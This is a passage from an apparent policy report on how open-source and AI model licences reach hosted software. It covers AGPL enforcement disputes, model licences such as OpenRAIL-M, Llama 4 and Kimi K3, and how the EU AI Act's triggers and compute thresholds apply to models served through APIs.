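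The SSPL drove away some users who were not selling MongoDB as a service. Packt Hub's *After Red Hat, Homebrew removes MongoDB from core formulas* reports that Red Hat dropped the database in January 2019 over the licence, and that Homebrew, a tool for installing software, later removed it from its main collection. Red Hat's Satellite product also moved to the database PostgreSQL, but its developers said PostgreSQL suited their data better, so the licence may not have been the main reason.

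Elastic changed the licence of its search engine, Elasticsearch, to stop Amazon from selling the software, and Amazon responded by maintaining a free competitor. Elasticsearch had been under the permissive Apache licence, and Amazon had sold a hosted version since 2015. In January 2021, Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* announced that users would have to choose between the SSPL and Elastic's own licence. The change took effect with version 7.11. Amazon took version 7.10.2, which was still under the Apache licence, and made a fork, a copy that is developed separately. AWS's *Introducing OpenSearch* presented the fork in April 2021, and version 1.0 followed in July, according to the OpenSearch project's own history.

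On 29 August 2024, Elastic announced that it would add the AGPL as a third licence option in the coming weeks. Elastic's *Elasticsearch Is Open Source. Again!* explains that an OSI-approved licence let the company use the term "open source" without argument. The company's *DevRel newsletter September 2024* says the option covers the free portions of the source code, which also remain available under the two earlier licences.

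Redis, a database that many websites use for fast temporary storage, went through the same sequence more quickly. According to RedMonk, it moved to a pair of licences, one of them the SSPL, in March 2024. A fork called Valkey followed, and on 1 May 2025 Redis added the AGPL as an option. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, explained that the SSPL had "failed to be accepted by the community". He didn't mention Valkey in that explanation, but RedMonk finds it implausible that the fork played no part in the decision.

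RedMonk sees the AGPL becoming the usual choice for companies that want both protection from cloud providers and the OSI's approval. The monitoring company Grafana and the storage company MinIO had already moved to it from the Apache licence in 2021. Vendors choose the AGPL despite the complaint that it is full of loopholes, most likely because they value it as a deterrent. Company bans on AGPL software, like Google's, keep some competitors from using the code and lead some customers to buy the commercial licence, however a court would interpret section 13.

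These episodes are weaker evidence about the effects of a broad duty than they first appear. Elastic and Redis had both started with permissive licences, so competitors could lawfully copy the last permissive version and build on it. Losing the open-source label probably also hurt them, regardless of what the SSPL required. And MongoDB has kept the SSPL. Even so, the SSPL's duty covered all of a host's tools, including those it had no right to publish, and it led to no notable release of cloud companies' management software. Elastic and Redis, meanwhile, each gained a free rival.

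A cloud provider cannot escape a statute by forking a program, but it can choose which models to offer. If a law required every host of M-1 to disclose all the software it used to run the model, a provider whose security tools belonged to other companies could not comply. It might drop M-1 and offer a model just below the law's threshold. A rule can cover hosts of unmodified models and require less, for instance only records and reports that the host can produce.

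## What does the enforcement record show?

In the best-known disputes over the Affero GPL, no court has decided what section 13 requires of a company that runs software as a service. The clearest example of a hosted service publishing its source code after a complaint is Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which did so after a letter, without a lawsuit. Courts have decided more about the older GPL licences, in cases about televisions, routers and office software. Those cases show who can sue over missing source code and what a successful complainant gets, though they don't involve the service gap.

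| Dispute | Who complained | How the breach came to light | Legal claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Social (2021) | Mastodon, the copyright holder | Visitors recognised the software and saw no source link | Section 13 of the AGPL | Truth Social posted source code; no lawsuit |
| Neo4j v. PureThink (from 2018) | Neo4j, the copyright holder | The defendants openly advertised their version | False advertising, and removal of a licence restriction | Rulings for Neo4j; defendants appealed |
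| Bambu Lab (2026) | Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity | Users examined software on their own computers | The AGPL's rules on distribution | The charity began to reverse-engineer the missing code |
| Steck v. AVM | A user | The source code he received was incomplete | The Lesser GPL | AVM supplied the missing scripts during the case |
| Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio (from 2021) | The same charity, as the buyer of a television | The television came with no offer of source | Breach of contract | Partial rulings; trial scheduled for August 2026 |

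### A letter to Truth Social

In October 2021, people found a way into Truth Social before its official launch. The site looked like Mastodon, a free program for running social networks that its developers publish under AGPLv3. In *Trump's new social media platform found using Mastodon code*, Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, wrote that the site seemed to be his program with "various visual adjustments". Mastodon's pages link to the source code by default, but Truth Social's did not. Its terms of service also described all the site's source code as owned by or licensed to the company, without mentioning Mastodon.

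On 26 October, Mastodon sent a formal letter to Truth Social's chief legal officer asking for the source code. Rochko gave the company 30 days, a period that comes from section 8 of the AGPL. Anyone who breaks the licence loses the right to copy and change the program, but a first-time offender who fixes the problem within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice gets that right back permanently. The FSF introduced this cure period in GPLv3. The period suits a complainant who wants source code more than money. It also lets a company wait until someone catches it, since a first breach may have few consequences if the company then acts quickly.

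Truth Social added an "Open Source" page to its legal documents, with a link to an archive of Mastodon's code. In an update dated 9 December, Rochko wrote that this "for now seems to bring them in compliance", but that a closer analysis would have to wait for the public launch. He didn't give the date of the upload, so it's unclear from his update whether Truth Social met the deadline.

The AGPL was unusually easy to enforce against Truth Social. The changes to Mastodon were visible on the screen, so the company could hardly claim to be running the program unmodified, and the press was watching. Rochko described the license as covering "any over-the-network service" that uses Mastodon, repeating a mistake that stayed on the FSF's own website until 2015. Section 13 covers only modified versions, so it would not have applied if Truth Social had run an exact copy. The company published some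 source code in response to the network clause, but Mastodon had to trust that this was the code on Truth Social's servers.

### Neo4j and the added restriction

Neo4j, which makes a database of the same name, sued a rival for distributing the software with fewer restrictions than Neo4j's licence imposed. The 2023 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* describes the database's licence as combining the AGPL's text with additional terms. One of these was the Commons Clause, which forbids selling the software, including as a paid hosted service. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*, the defendants forked the database, renamed it ONgDB and distributed it under the AGPL alone.

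Section 7 of the AGPL gave them an argument for doing so, since it allows someone who receives a program with "a further restriction" attached to remove that restriction. The district court read this narrowly. In a passage that Open Source Initiative's *User beware* reproduces, it reasoned that because the AGPL defines "you" as the licensee, the ban on further restrictions binds people who receive the software and pass it on, but not the company that originally licensed it.

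The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a preliminary injunction that stopped the defendants from calling ONgDB a free and open-source version of Neo4j's product. The Open Source Initiative welcomed this as confirmation that sellers can't call software open source without an open-source licence. The decision is weaker support for that claim than this suggests, because it sets no precedent and rests on the same reading of section 7, under which recipients may remove only the restrictions that an earlier licensee added. Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that enforces copyleft licences, stressed that the injunction was only preliminary and argued that the court was wrong about the right to remove the clause.

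A second appeal, number 24-5538, concerns that question. In January 2025 the charity Software Freedom Conservancy filed a brief supporting the defendants, which it announced in *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025). It warned that the lower court's reading could "radically alter" how people understand other GPL licences too, because they contain the same wording. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have published a decision in this appeal.

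The appeal is unlikely to clarify section 13, because nobody accused the defendants of hiding source code from users of a service. The case is more useful for showing how literally a court can read the words that define who owes a duty. The FSF addressed its rule to "you", and the court read that word as excluding Neo4j because Neo4j was the licensor.

### Bambu Lab's printers

The dispute over Bambu Lab, a maker of 3D printers, concerns Bambu Studio, an AGPL program that runs on customers' computers and connects to the company's servers. The program is a slicer, which turns a digital design into the thin layers that a printer lays down. Bambu has said publicly for four years that it adapted the program from a competitor's AGPL slicer, so the complainants didn't have to prove where the code came from. In May 2026, Software Freedom Conservancy's *Comprehensive Response to Bambu's AGPLv3 Violations*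 (2026) listed two breaches that the charity had confirmed.

The first concerns a networking library that Bambu Studio prompts users to install and whose source Bambu does not publish. The AGPL's definition of Corresponding Source includes linked components that a program is "specifically designed to require". On the charity's reading, Bambu must supply the library's source. This is a much easier case than Tern's separate spam filter because Bambu gives its library to users and the library runs as part of the slicer.

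The second concerns Paweł Jarczak, a developer and Bambu customer. He changed another AGPL slicer, Orca Slicer, so it could communicate with Bambu's servers without the closed library. Bambu demanded that he take his version down, and he complied under protest. The charity says Bambu claimed that its terms of service override the AGPL. It argues that the demand broke section 10 of the licence, which forbids further restrictions on the rights the licence grants.

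Jarczak's right to publish a modified slicer looks strong, but his right to connect it to Bambu's servers is less certain. The AGPL's rules on consumer devices allow a manufacturer to refuse network access to modified software that harms the network or breaks its communication rules. Bambu might rely on this exception. If it succeeded, customers could have all of the slicer's source code and still be unable to use versions they have modified with Bambu's online service.

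In its complaint, the charity relied on the ordinary rules for software that a company hands over and did not cite section 13, although it described code on Bambu's servers as "source-unavailable parts" of Bambu Studio. Rather than begin with a lawsuit, it started a project to reverse-engineer the library, because it thought this would produce results "more quickly than legal action possibly can". It also took over the maintenance of Jarczak's version. Reverse engineering is possible here because users have the library's compiled code, which they would not have for a program that Bambu kept on its own servers.

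### Who can sue

Rochko could threaten Truth Social because Mastodon's developers hold the copyright in its code. People who only use a service have more difficulty enforcing its license, since normally only the copyright owner can bring a copyright claim. Software Freedom Conservancy is trying to get around this limit by suing Vizio, a television maker, under contract law.

The charity had received reports about Vizio since 2012. In 2018 it bought one of the company's televisions and found no offer of source code, according to Gingerich's *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*. The televisions contain more than a dozen programs under GPLv2 or the Lesser GPL, a milder licence used mainly for libraries. In October 2021 the charity sued in a California state court as a third-party beneficiary, someone a contract was meant to benefit but who did not make it. If that argument succeeds, anyone who buys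 a product containing GPL software might be able to demand the source code, even if they wrote none of it.

Vizio replied that this was really a copyright claim and belonged in federal court. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case* explains that a federal judge sent the case back to state court because a demand for source code under a contract contains an "extra element" beyond copyright. Vizio repeated its argument there, and in December 2023 the state court refused to dismiss the case.

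On 4 December 2025, Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling in the charity's favour. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reports that she tentatively found a direct contract between the charity and Vizio, formed when the charity's systems administrator asked Vizio for the source code to a television the charity had bought. She tentatively rejected the third-party argument, mainly on procedural grounds. A tentative ruling shows only which way a judge is leaning before the hearing, and three weeks later the charity was still waiting for a decision. If the final decision adopts the same reasoning, a buyer who asks for source code could have a claim, but whether other beneficiaries have one would remain unsettled.

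Users of an online service might similarly argue that the licence was meant to benefit them, because section 13 requires an offer to "all users" who interact with a modified program remotely. The Vizio case would help them only partly, because the charity had bought a product, while many website users have bought nothing.

The trial was due to begin on 12 January 2026. Four days earlier, the court cancelled a hearing about an hour before it was due to start and took the trial off the calendar, because an older case needed more time. In the charity's account of the delay, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026), Bradley Kühn accepted that the court had a good reason. By May, the trial had a new date of 10 August. Slashdot's *Yearslong Fight Over Users' Right To Tweak Smart TV Software* (2026) reported that the charity expected a ruling three to six months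 after the trial ended. Even if the trial began on that date, the decision might not come until 2027, fifteen years after the first reports about Vizio.

### What a successful complainant gets

The charity has asked for "specific performance" rather than money. This is a court order requiring Vizio to do what the contract requires, which here means handing over the source code. The two sides also dispute whether that includes everything needed to put changed software back on the television.

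GPLv2 defines source code to include "the scripts used to control compilation and installation" of a program. Vizio asked Orange County Superior Court to rule that this doesn't oblige it to help owners reinstall modified software on the same television while keeping the television working properly. The judge agreed on 23 December 2025. The court's *Minute Order* (2025) holds that Vizio must provide the source so that people can obtain it, change it and use it in other applications, but need not ensure that its televisions still work after owners reinstall modified software. The judge wrote that the licence could easily have included such a requirement, and that "the absence of such language is dispositive".

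The charity replied the next day, in Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), that it had never asked for this. It doesn't expect Vizio's own television application to run on modified software, just as someone who installs Linux on a Windows laptop doesn't expect Microsoft Word to keep working. It still claims a right to the installation scripts. But the order quotes an earlier written answer in which the charity said that a skilled person should be able to install the compiled software on the same device with "all features of the original program" retained. That phrase could mean only the copyleft program's features, as the charity would presumably say, but the judge thought it could reasonably include the broader demand.

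Vizio had also pointed out that GPLv3 contains an express rule about reinstallation, which suggested that GPLv2 had none. The judge did not need this argument because she found GPLv2's text clear by itself. A judge who read section 13 the same way would be unlikely to extend the word "modify" to hosts that run a program unchanged, however well that would serve the licence's purpose.

In Germany, Sebastian Steck sued the router manufacturer AVM for the complete source code for libraries in its product, including the installation scripts. Software Freedom Conservancy paid for the lawsuit. AVM gave him the scripts before the final decision, so the court did not have to rule on what the licence requires. AVM had to pay the costs of the case and did not appeal.

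A company can satisfy the person who sues it while leaving everyone else's copy of the source incomplete, as Steck's case shows. According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Court documents and source code of successful SFC-funded lawsuit in Germany*, AVM sent the scripts only to Steck and did not post them on its website. The charity published them itself, as the Lesser GPL allows anyone to do. The lawsuit covered only programs under that licence, and the charity says AVM still hasn't supplied the equivalent scripts for Linux, which is under GPLv2.

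Copyright holders who sell commercial licences can claim damages more easily. Artifex, which offers its document software Ghostscript under both a copyleft licence and a paid one, sued the South Korean company Hancom for using it in an office product without complying with either. In 2017 a federal court in California allowed a contract claim to go ahead and accepted that a jury could base damages on the price of the commercial licence. They later settled. Artifex has a price list to support such a calculation, but a volunteer project that has never sold a licence would find its loss much harder to calculate, as would a user who only wants to read the code.

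### Breaches that nobody outside can see

The complainants against Vizio, AVM and Bambu could examine a television, a router's software and a library on a personal computer, respectively. Truth Social had a recognisable interface. But suppose Tern modifies an AGPL database behind its blogging platform. Readers see the blog posts, but may be unable to tell from the page which database stores them or whether Tern has changed it. Someone outside Tern would probably learn of the change only from an employee or an error message that exposed it by accident.

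Copyleft enforcers rarely look for such cases. Software Freedom Conservancy says it does not normally search for violations, and it described its plan to keep watching Bambu as an exception. The Conservancy depends on donations. Its summer 2026 appeal for the right to repair software passed its $250,007 target, and it is using part of the money to hire a full-time litigator.

When a company publishes source code, outsiders may still be unsure whether it is the right code. heise online's *TV Software* raises this problem about the Vizio ruling, questioning how a television's owner can check that the published source matches the installed software if the television accepts only software signed with the manufacturer's keys. The owner can at least study the installed program, whereas a user of Truth Social has only the archive and the website's behaviour to study.

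Many complaints also end out of public view. When the Vizio case began, the National Law Review observed that open-source disputes don't usually reach court, because the groups that enforce the licences tend to settle them first. Some settlements become public, but their terms do not. FOSS Force's *Judge Signals Win for Software Freedom Conservancy in Vizio GPL Case* (2025) reports that Monsoon Multimedia settled a GPL case in 2007 for an undisclosed sum. German courts do not publish their case files by default, which limited what the charity could release about AVM. The charity says it is pursuing dozens of other enforcement actions, far more than the handful that have attracted attention.

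Lawsuits can also affect companies that nobody sues. After the reinstallation ruling, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) urged businesses to check whether their use of open-source software might require them to disclose their own code. Some businesses will have changed their products after advice like this, and others will have stopped using copyleft programs, as Google did with the AGPL. Neither decision would normally leave a public record.

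We cannot estimate how often companies obey section 13 of the AGPL from the small number of known disputes over hosted software. Disputes would be rare if most companies complied, but also if most breaches stayed hidden or if companies that disliked the AGPL avoided it. The known disputes do show how much the licence depends on outsiders noticing a problem, since section 13 gives nobody the right to inspect a server.

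## Do AI model licences cover hosted models?

Several AI model licences cover hosted models. Some treat any hosting as distribution, even if the host hasn't changed the model, so they go further than the Affero GPL, whose section 13 applies only to a host that has modified the program. However, the AI licences require much less of hosts. None of those compared here makes a host publish weights, training code or data. Depending on the licence, a host must instead pass on rules about how people may use the model, display the model's name, or negotiate with the developer.

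The oldest of them is OpenRAIL-M, by the research collaboration BigScience (2022). RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence". Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* govern its earlier Gemma models, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) governs Llama 4. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI added a clause to the permissive MIT licence for its Kimi K2 models. It later wrote a new licence, which accompanies the weights on its *Kimi-K3* page.

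| Licence | Words that reach a host | What the host must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | "Distribution" includes "API-based or web access" | Put the licence's use restrictions into its users' terms |
| Gemma terms | "Distribution" includes offering the model "or its functionality" as a hosted service | Put Google's use restrictions into its users' terms |
| Llama 4 | "make available" a "product or service" that contains the model | Display "Built with Llama" |
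| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | "used for" a large commercial product or service | Display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | "Model as a Service", or use in a large commercial product | Sign an agreement with Moonshot, display the model's name, or both |

### Licences that define hosting as distribution

OpenRAIL-M lets people host a model for others "with or without modifications" if they meet its conditions. Suppose Tern, the blogging company, takes an OpenRAIL model and offers it unchanged to its bloggers as a writing assistant. The AGPL would place no conditions on Tern for hosting an unmodified program, but OpenRAIL-M requires Tern to write thirteen use restrictions into its terms of service as an enforceable provision and make its users comply. One restriction forbids using the model to give medical advice, and another forbids posting its output without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

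A second collaboration, BigCode, which makes models that write software, uses the verb "Share" for the same idea. According to its *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* page, anyone who builds a coding assistant on BigCode's model and sells access through an API must include the restrictions in the assistant's terms of service.

The Gemma terms follow OpenRAIL-M closely, but Google considered which duties make sense when no files change hands. Anyone who distributes Gemma must attach a text file with a legal notice, unless they distribute it "through a Hosted Service". The duty to pass on the use restrictions has no such exception. Both licences also require distributors to give third-party "recipients" of the model a copy of the licence, but it is unclear whether someone who only sends requests to a server is a recipient. A licence that explicitly defines hosting can therefore still leave a duty unclear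 if its drafters wrote that duty with downloads in mind.

Neither definition covers a company's own staff, because distribution means sharing with a third party. BigScience also excludes companies under common control from the term "third party". The use restrictions still apply to staff.

### Licences that depend on the product

Meta never defines hosting, but its Llama 4 licence covers anyone who makes available a product or service that "contains" the model. Arguably, a website does not contain weights that its visitors never receive. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* leaves little doubt that the company disagrees, since it applies the duty to display "Built with Llama" to any service that is "built on or incorporates" Llama, such as an existing service with a new AI feature. According to the FAQ, the words should appear in the title or first few sentences of the announcement, and a mention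 on the last page of a four-page article would not be prominent enough. Meta also expects these services to provide the licence or a link to it, although the licence itself requires a copy only alongside the Llama materials.

A separate clause requires a company to ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4 came out. Visitors to an online service count as users, so the clause applies even if the company keeps the model on a server. But only that month's user count matters, so a company that grows past 700 million later does not need to ask.

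Moonshot's first clause, from July 2025, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, was simpler still. If the model "is used for" a commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the company must prominently display "Kimi K2" on the user interface. The requirement depends on the size of the business, however it deploys the model. Duan (2025), in the licensing mailing list thread *A new kind of badgeware license?*, objected that the other terms were vague. Duan questioned whether Kimi is "used for" a company's products if the company uses it only to clean training data for the different model behind them. Duan also couldn't tell what counted as a derivative work, or whose users to count when one company sublicenses the model to another.

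The Kimi K3 licence of July 2026 keeps the display clause and adds one aimed at hosts. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving third parties access to the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A host offering this service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. The definition excludes products that embed the model in specific features and companies that only relay requests to someone else's servers. It would cover a cloud company selling API access, but probably not Tern's writing assistant.

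Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the revenue threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Even so, on the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. They may not all have signed agreements. But a large host can comply with the K3 licence by making a deal, whereas MongoDB's SSPL required hosts to publish software that many had no right to publish.

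### Cursor and the missing name

In 2026 Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Its launch materials presented the model as Cursor's own and did not mention an outside base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A developer then found signs of the model's origin in Cursor's API. Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose licence had the same display clause as K2's, except that it used the newer model's name. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a blog post, argues that Moonshot wrote the clause "precisely for this scenario" and notes that Cursor's interface showed only the name Composer 2.

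Cursor said nothing for some hours. Then Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, acknowledged the Kimi base on social media. He said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss". Moonshot supported Cursor in a post from its Kimi account, saying that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses.

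Robinson's figure would have been a weak defence under the public licence, which covers "any derivative works" regardless of how much work the modifier added. The partnership matters more, because if it came with its own terms, the display clause may never have applied to Cursor. Either way, the complaint had little force once Moonshot, the licensor, said the arrangement was authorised. Composer 2's users had no say in this, and they learned which model it was built on only because a developer checked.

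The clause plainly covered online products, so Cursor did not benefit from a service gap, but the clause created no duty to users. The K3 licence makes this clearer by exempting anyone who gets the model through one of Moonshot's "certified inference partners" from both the hosting clause and the display clause. A company in Cursor's position could now buy access from a certified host and leave out the model's name. That is reasonable for Moonshot, which earns money from its partners, but a transparency law with the same exemption would let the developer sell permission not to tell users which model they are using.

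### How common these terms are

Most popular open-weight models come with no condition on hosting. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They recorded each model's licence, any acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses) and any words related to safety.

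Of the models sampled, 425 (85%) had an explicit licence. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the sample, led by Apache 2.0 with 223 models and MIT with 63. Custom licences that include a use policy, such as Llama's and the RAIL family, covered 17.8%, and Gemma's another 3.4%. The count treats every model equally, so it doesn't show how many people use hosted versions of each. It also doesn't separate licences that mention hosting from those that don't. The share that mentions hosting must be well below the total for custom licences, because that total includes Llama's licence, which doesn't define hosting.

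Since that count, two of the largest companies with custom terms have used a permissive licence for new models. Google put its new models under Apache 2.0, as *Gemma 4* (2026) announces, so the hosted-service clause in its older terms does not apply to them. Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released on 10 August 2026, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. Apache 2.0's conditions apply to redistribution, so they do not cover a company that only hosts one of these models unchanged and gives nobody a copy. Google and Meta could drop the clauses that covered hosts without anyone else's agreement.

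### Does anyone own the weights?

Most of these licences also rely on copyright, which may not cover model weights. A copyright licence has force because copying the work without permission would be unlawful. Courts accept that people can hold copyright in source code. Chae and colleagues report no settled precedent for weights, but consider them less likely to qualify because copyright requires a human author. People design the training process, but an automated calculation sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. If nobody holds copyright in the weights, someone who obtains a copy may not need the licence.

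Ultralytics, a company that makes image-recognition models, publishes its YOLO models under the AGPL. Suppose a car-park operator uses Ultralytics' code to train a model on its own photographs of number plates, then runs the result as an online service. Section 13 of the licence would apply to any changes the operator made to the code, but it is less clear that it would cover the trained weights. They contain no lines of Ultralytics' program, and most of what distinguishes them came from the photographs. To bring them under the AGPL, Ultralytics would have to persuade a court that the weights are an adaptation of its program under copyright law. Its case would be stronger if the operator had started from Ultralytics' own trained weights, but only if copyright protects those weights.

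Even if a licensor won a case against an operator, it would still be unclear what the operator had to publish. The AGPL requires the source code needed to generate the program. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that weights have no equivalent of source code, because they depend jointly on the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools and the hardware. Publishing only one of these would not let an outsider rebuild the model or check that the published weights came from the stated process.

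Developers can rely on contract law instead, which doesn't require copyright. Meta's licence takes effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or uses the model. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Someone who gets the weights from a third party without seeing any terms may not have agreed to them. Chae and colleagues also propose a new licence, based on Apache 2.0, that would cover legal rights besides copyright and attach a use policy. It would remove the conflict between permissive licences and use policies, but a developer would still need some right in the weights, or the user's agreement, to enforce it.

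### A licence cannot bind the owner

Even if courts settled all these doubts in the licensors' favour, Marlow would not need a licence to run its own model. It could write the strictest terms for other hosts of M-1, keep the weights and serve the model through its own API without being bound by those terms.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only on its own platform from 16 July 2026 until it released the weights on 27 July. During that time no outside host had a copy, so a licence on the weights would have bound nobody. After the release, the licence restricted large companies that sold access to K3, but it did not restrict Moonshot, which also sold access.

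Different licence wording would not help. The BigScience licence defines "You" partly as anyone "making use of the Model", which, read alone, could include the owner. But the licence is an agreement between "You and Licensor", and if Marlow were both, only Marlow could enforce it against Marlow. The argument in the Vizio case, that a contract can benefit people who never signed it, still requires a contract between two parties.

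If an owner only hosts its model, any duty on it must therefore come from something other than a licence. A bank that buys access to M-1 could insist on a contract that requires prompt notice of failures, but other customers would gain nothing from that promise, and Marlow could refuse the sale. A government that pays for part of the training could require evaluation access in return, whether Marlow later releases the model or hosts it. This would reach only developers that want public funding, and the richest may not. Unlike a contract or a funding condition, a statute doesn't need Marlow's consent.

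### Developers that build on other people's work

If Marlow had built M-1 on another developer's model, as Cursor did with Kimi, and that model had an OpenRAIL licence, Marlow would be a licensee and its API would count as distribution. Marlow would still be bound by the licence after training the model further, because OpenRAIL-M covers modified versions. It also covers new models trained to imitate the original from its outputs, and the Gemma terms cover both cases too. The Llama 4 licence lets people train other models on Llama's outputs, but the name of any such model they make available must begin with "Llama".

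The licences on code Marlow uses can bind it too. If it modified an AGPL program to handle users' requests, section 13 might require it to offer that program's source, though not M-1's weights. AI has made this kind of duty easier to avoid. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a program that detects how a text file encodes its characters, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days, then replaced its copyleft licence with the MIT licence. Hatta cites an analysis that found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The original author objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well to claim independence, and no court has considered the dispute. A company with Marlow's resources could probably replace most small copyleft components this way.

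Training data may also come with conditions. Chae and colleagues say that software licences generally don't cover rights in training data. The holders of those rights could therefore still make a claim against Marlow, even if it complied with every licence on its code and weights.

The model's developer or a site distributing it would also have to notice a breach. Meta states that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of Llama models that other companies run. Sites that distribute models can enforce some rules, but only for what passes through them. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how a researcher, Yannic Kilcher, trained an existing open model on posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan in 2022. He let the resulting chatbot post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which eventually blocked access to it. Hugging Face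 could stop the downloads, but Kilcher himself had to switch off the bot he was running.

The duties in these licences also reflect what upstream developers care about, which is credit, payment and limits on harmful use, rather than what a legislature would want most. None of the licences requires a host to give evaluators access or report incidents. Marlow can also choose its obligations through its choice of base model. If it started from a model under Apache 2.0, it could host its own version and owe the original developer almost nothing.

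## Which acts trigger duties under current AI laws?

The main AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and China all cover at least some models that developers serve only through an API. But they treat Marlow's six options differently, and some of the differences favour publishing a model's weights over hosting it.

To compare the laws, suppose M-1 has a trillion weights, all used at every step, and Marlow trained it on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb estimates six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the training took about 6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13 operations, or 2 × 10^26. Suppose also that Marlow's revenue last year was $900 million. These figures put M-1 and Marlow above every threshold in the four laws, so any difference between the modes comes from the wording of the trigger.

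### The EU: supplying a model "for distribution or use"

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do many different tasks. A provider develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The definitions appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Placing a model on the market is its "first making available" there. Making it available means supplying it "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

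The word "use" avoids the gap that GPLv3 left for services. When Marlow answers requests from its own servers, nobody receives a copy of M-1, but Marlow is still supplying the model for people to use.

Recital 97 of the Act, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* page, removes most of the remaining doubt by listing APIs alongside software libraries, downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines add cloud services, mobile apps and copies installed on a customer's own infrastructure. The recital also covers a developer that builds its own model into its own product, so Marlow could not avoid the rules by offering only a chat application.

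Staff use is harder to classify. The recital excludes purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. According to the next sentence, however, the most advanced models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. M-1 is one of these models, so it is unclear whether the obligations apply if only Marlow's staff use it.

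The guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but it may amend or withdraw them, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Recitals don't create duties by themselves either, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do. The coverage of APIs is fairly secure because it rests on the Act's own definition and a recital that mentions APIs. Other parts of the Commission's reading, including its treatment of modified models, have much less support in the Act.

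### The 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do and sets no numerical threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. The threshold is only a guide. A model that can only play chess is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model may qualify with less training computation than the threshold.

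The Act itself sets the higher threshold, at 10^25 operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The model then counts as having systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

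Marlow would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training M-1 would take more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Since developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A developer planning to sell a model in the EU may therefore have to give this notice months before anyone outside the company can use the model.

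Whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold depends partly on which computing its developer must count. According to the guidelines, Marlow must include the computing it uses to generate private training data, even data it later discards. It need not include the computing used to train a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. Suppose Marlow kept M-1 for its staff and sold only M-1 Mini, a distilled version that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. M-1 Mini would fall below the threshold even though it had learned from a model far above it. The Commission could still designate M-1 Mini, but would have to justify doing so.

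The Commission can change that threshold without a new Act, and it may do so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing the news service MLex, reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Section 13 of the Affero GPL applies to almost any change to a program. The Commission sets a much higher threshold for AI models, treating a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it considers whether the change used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

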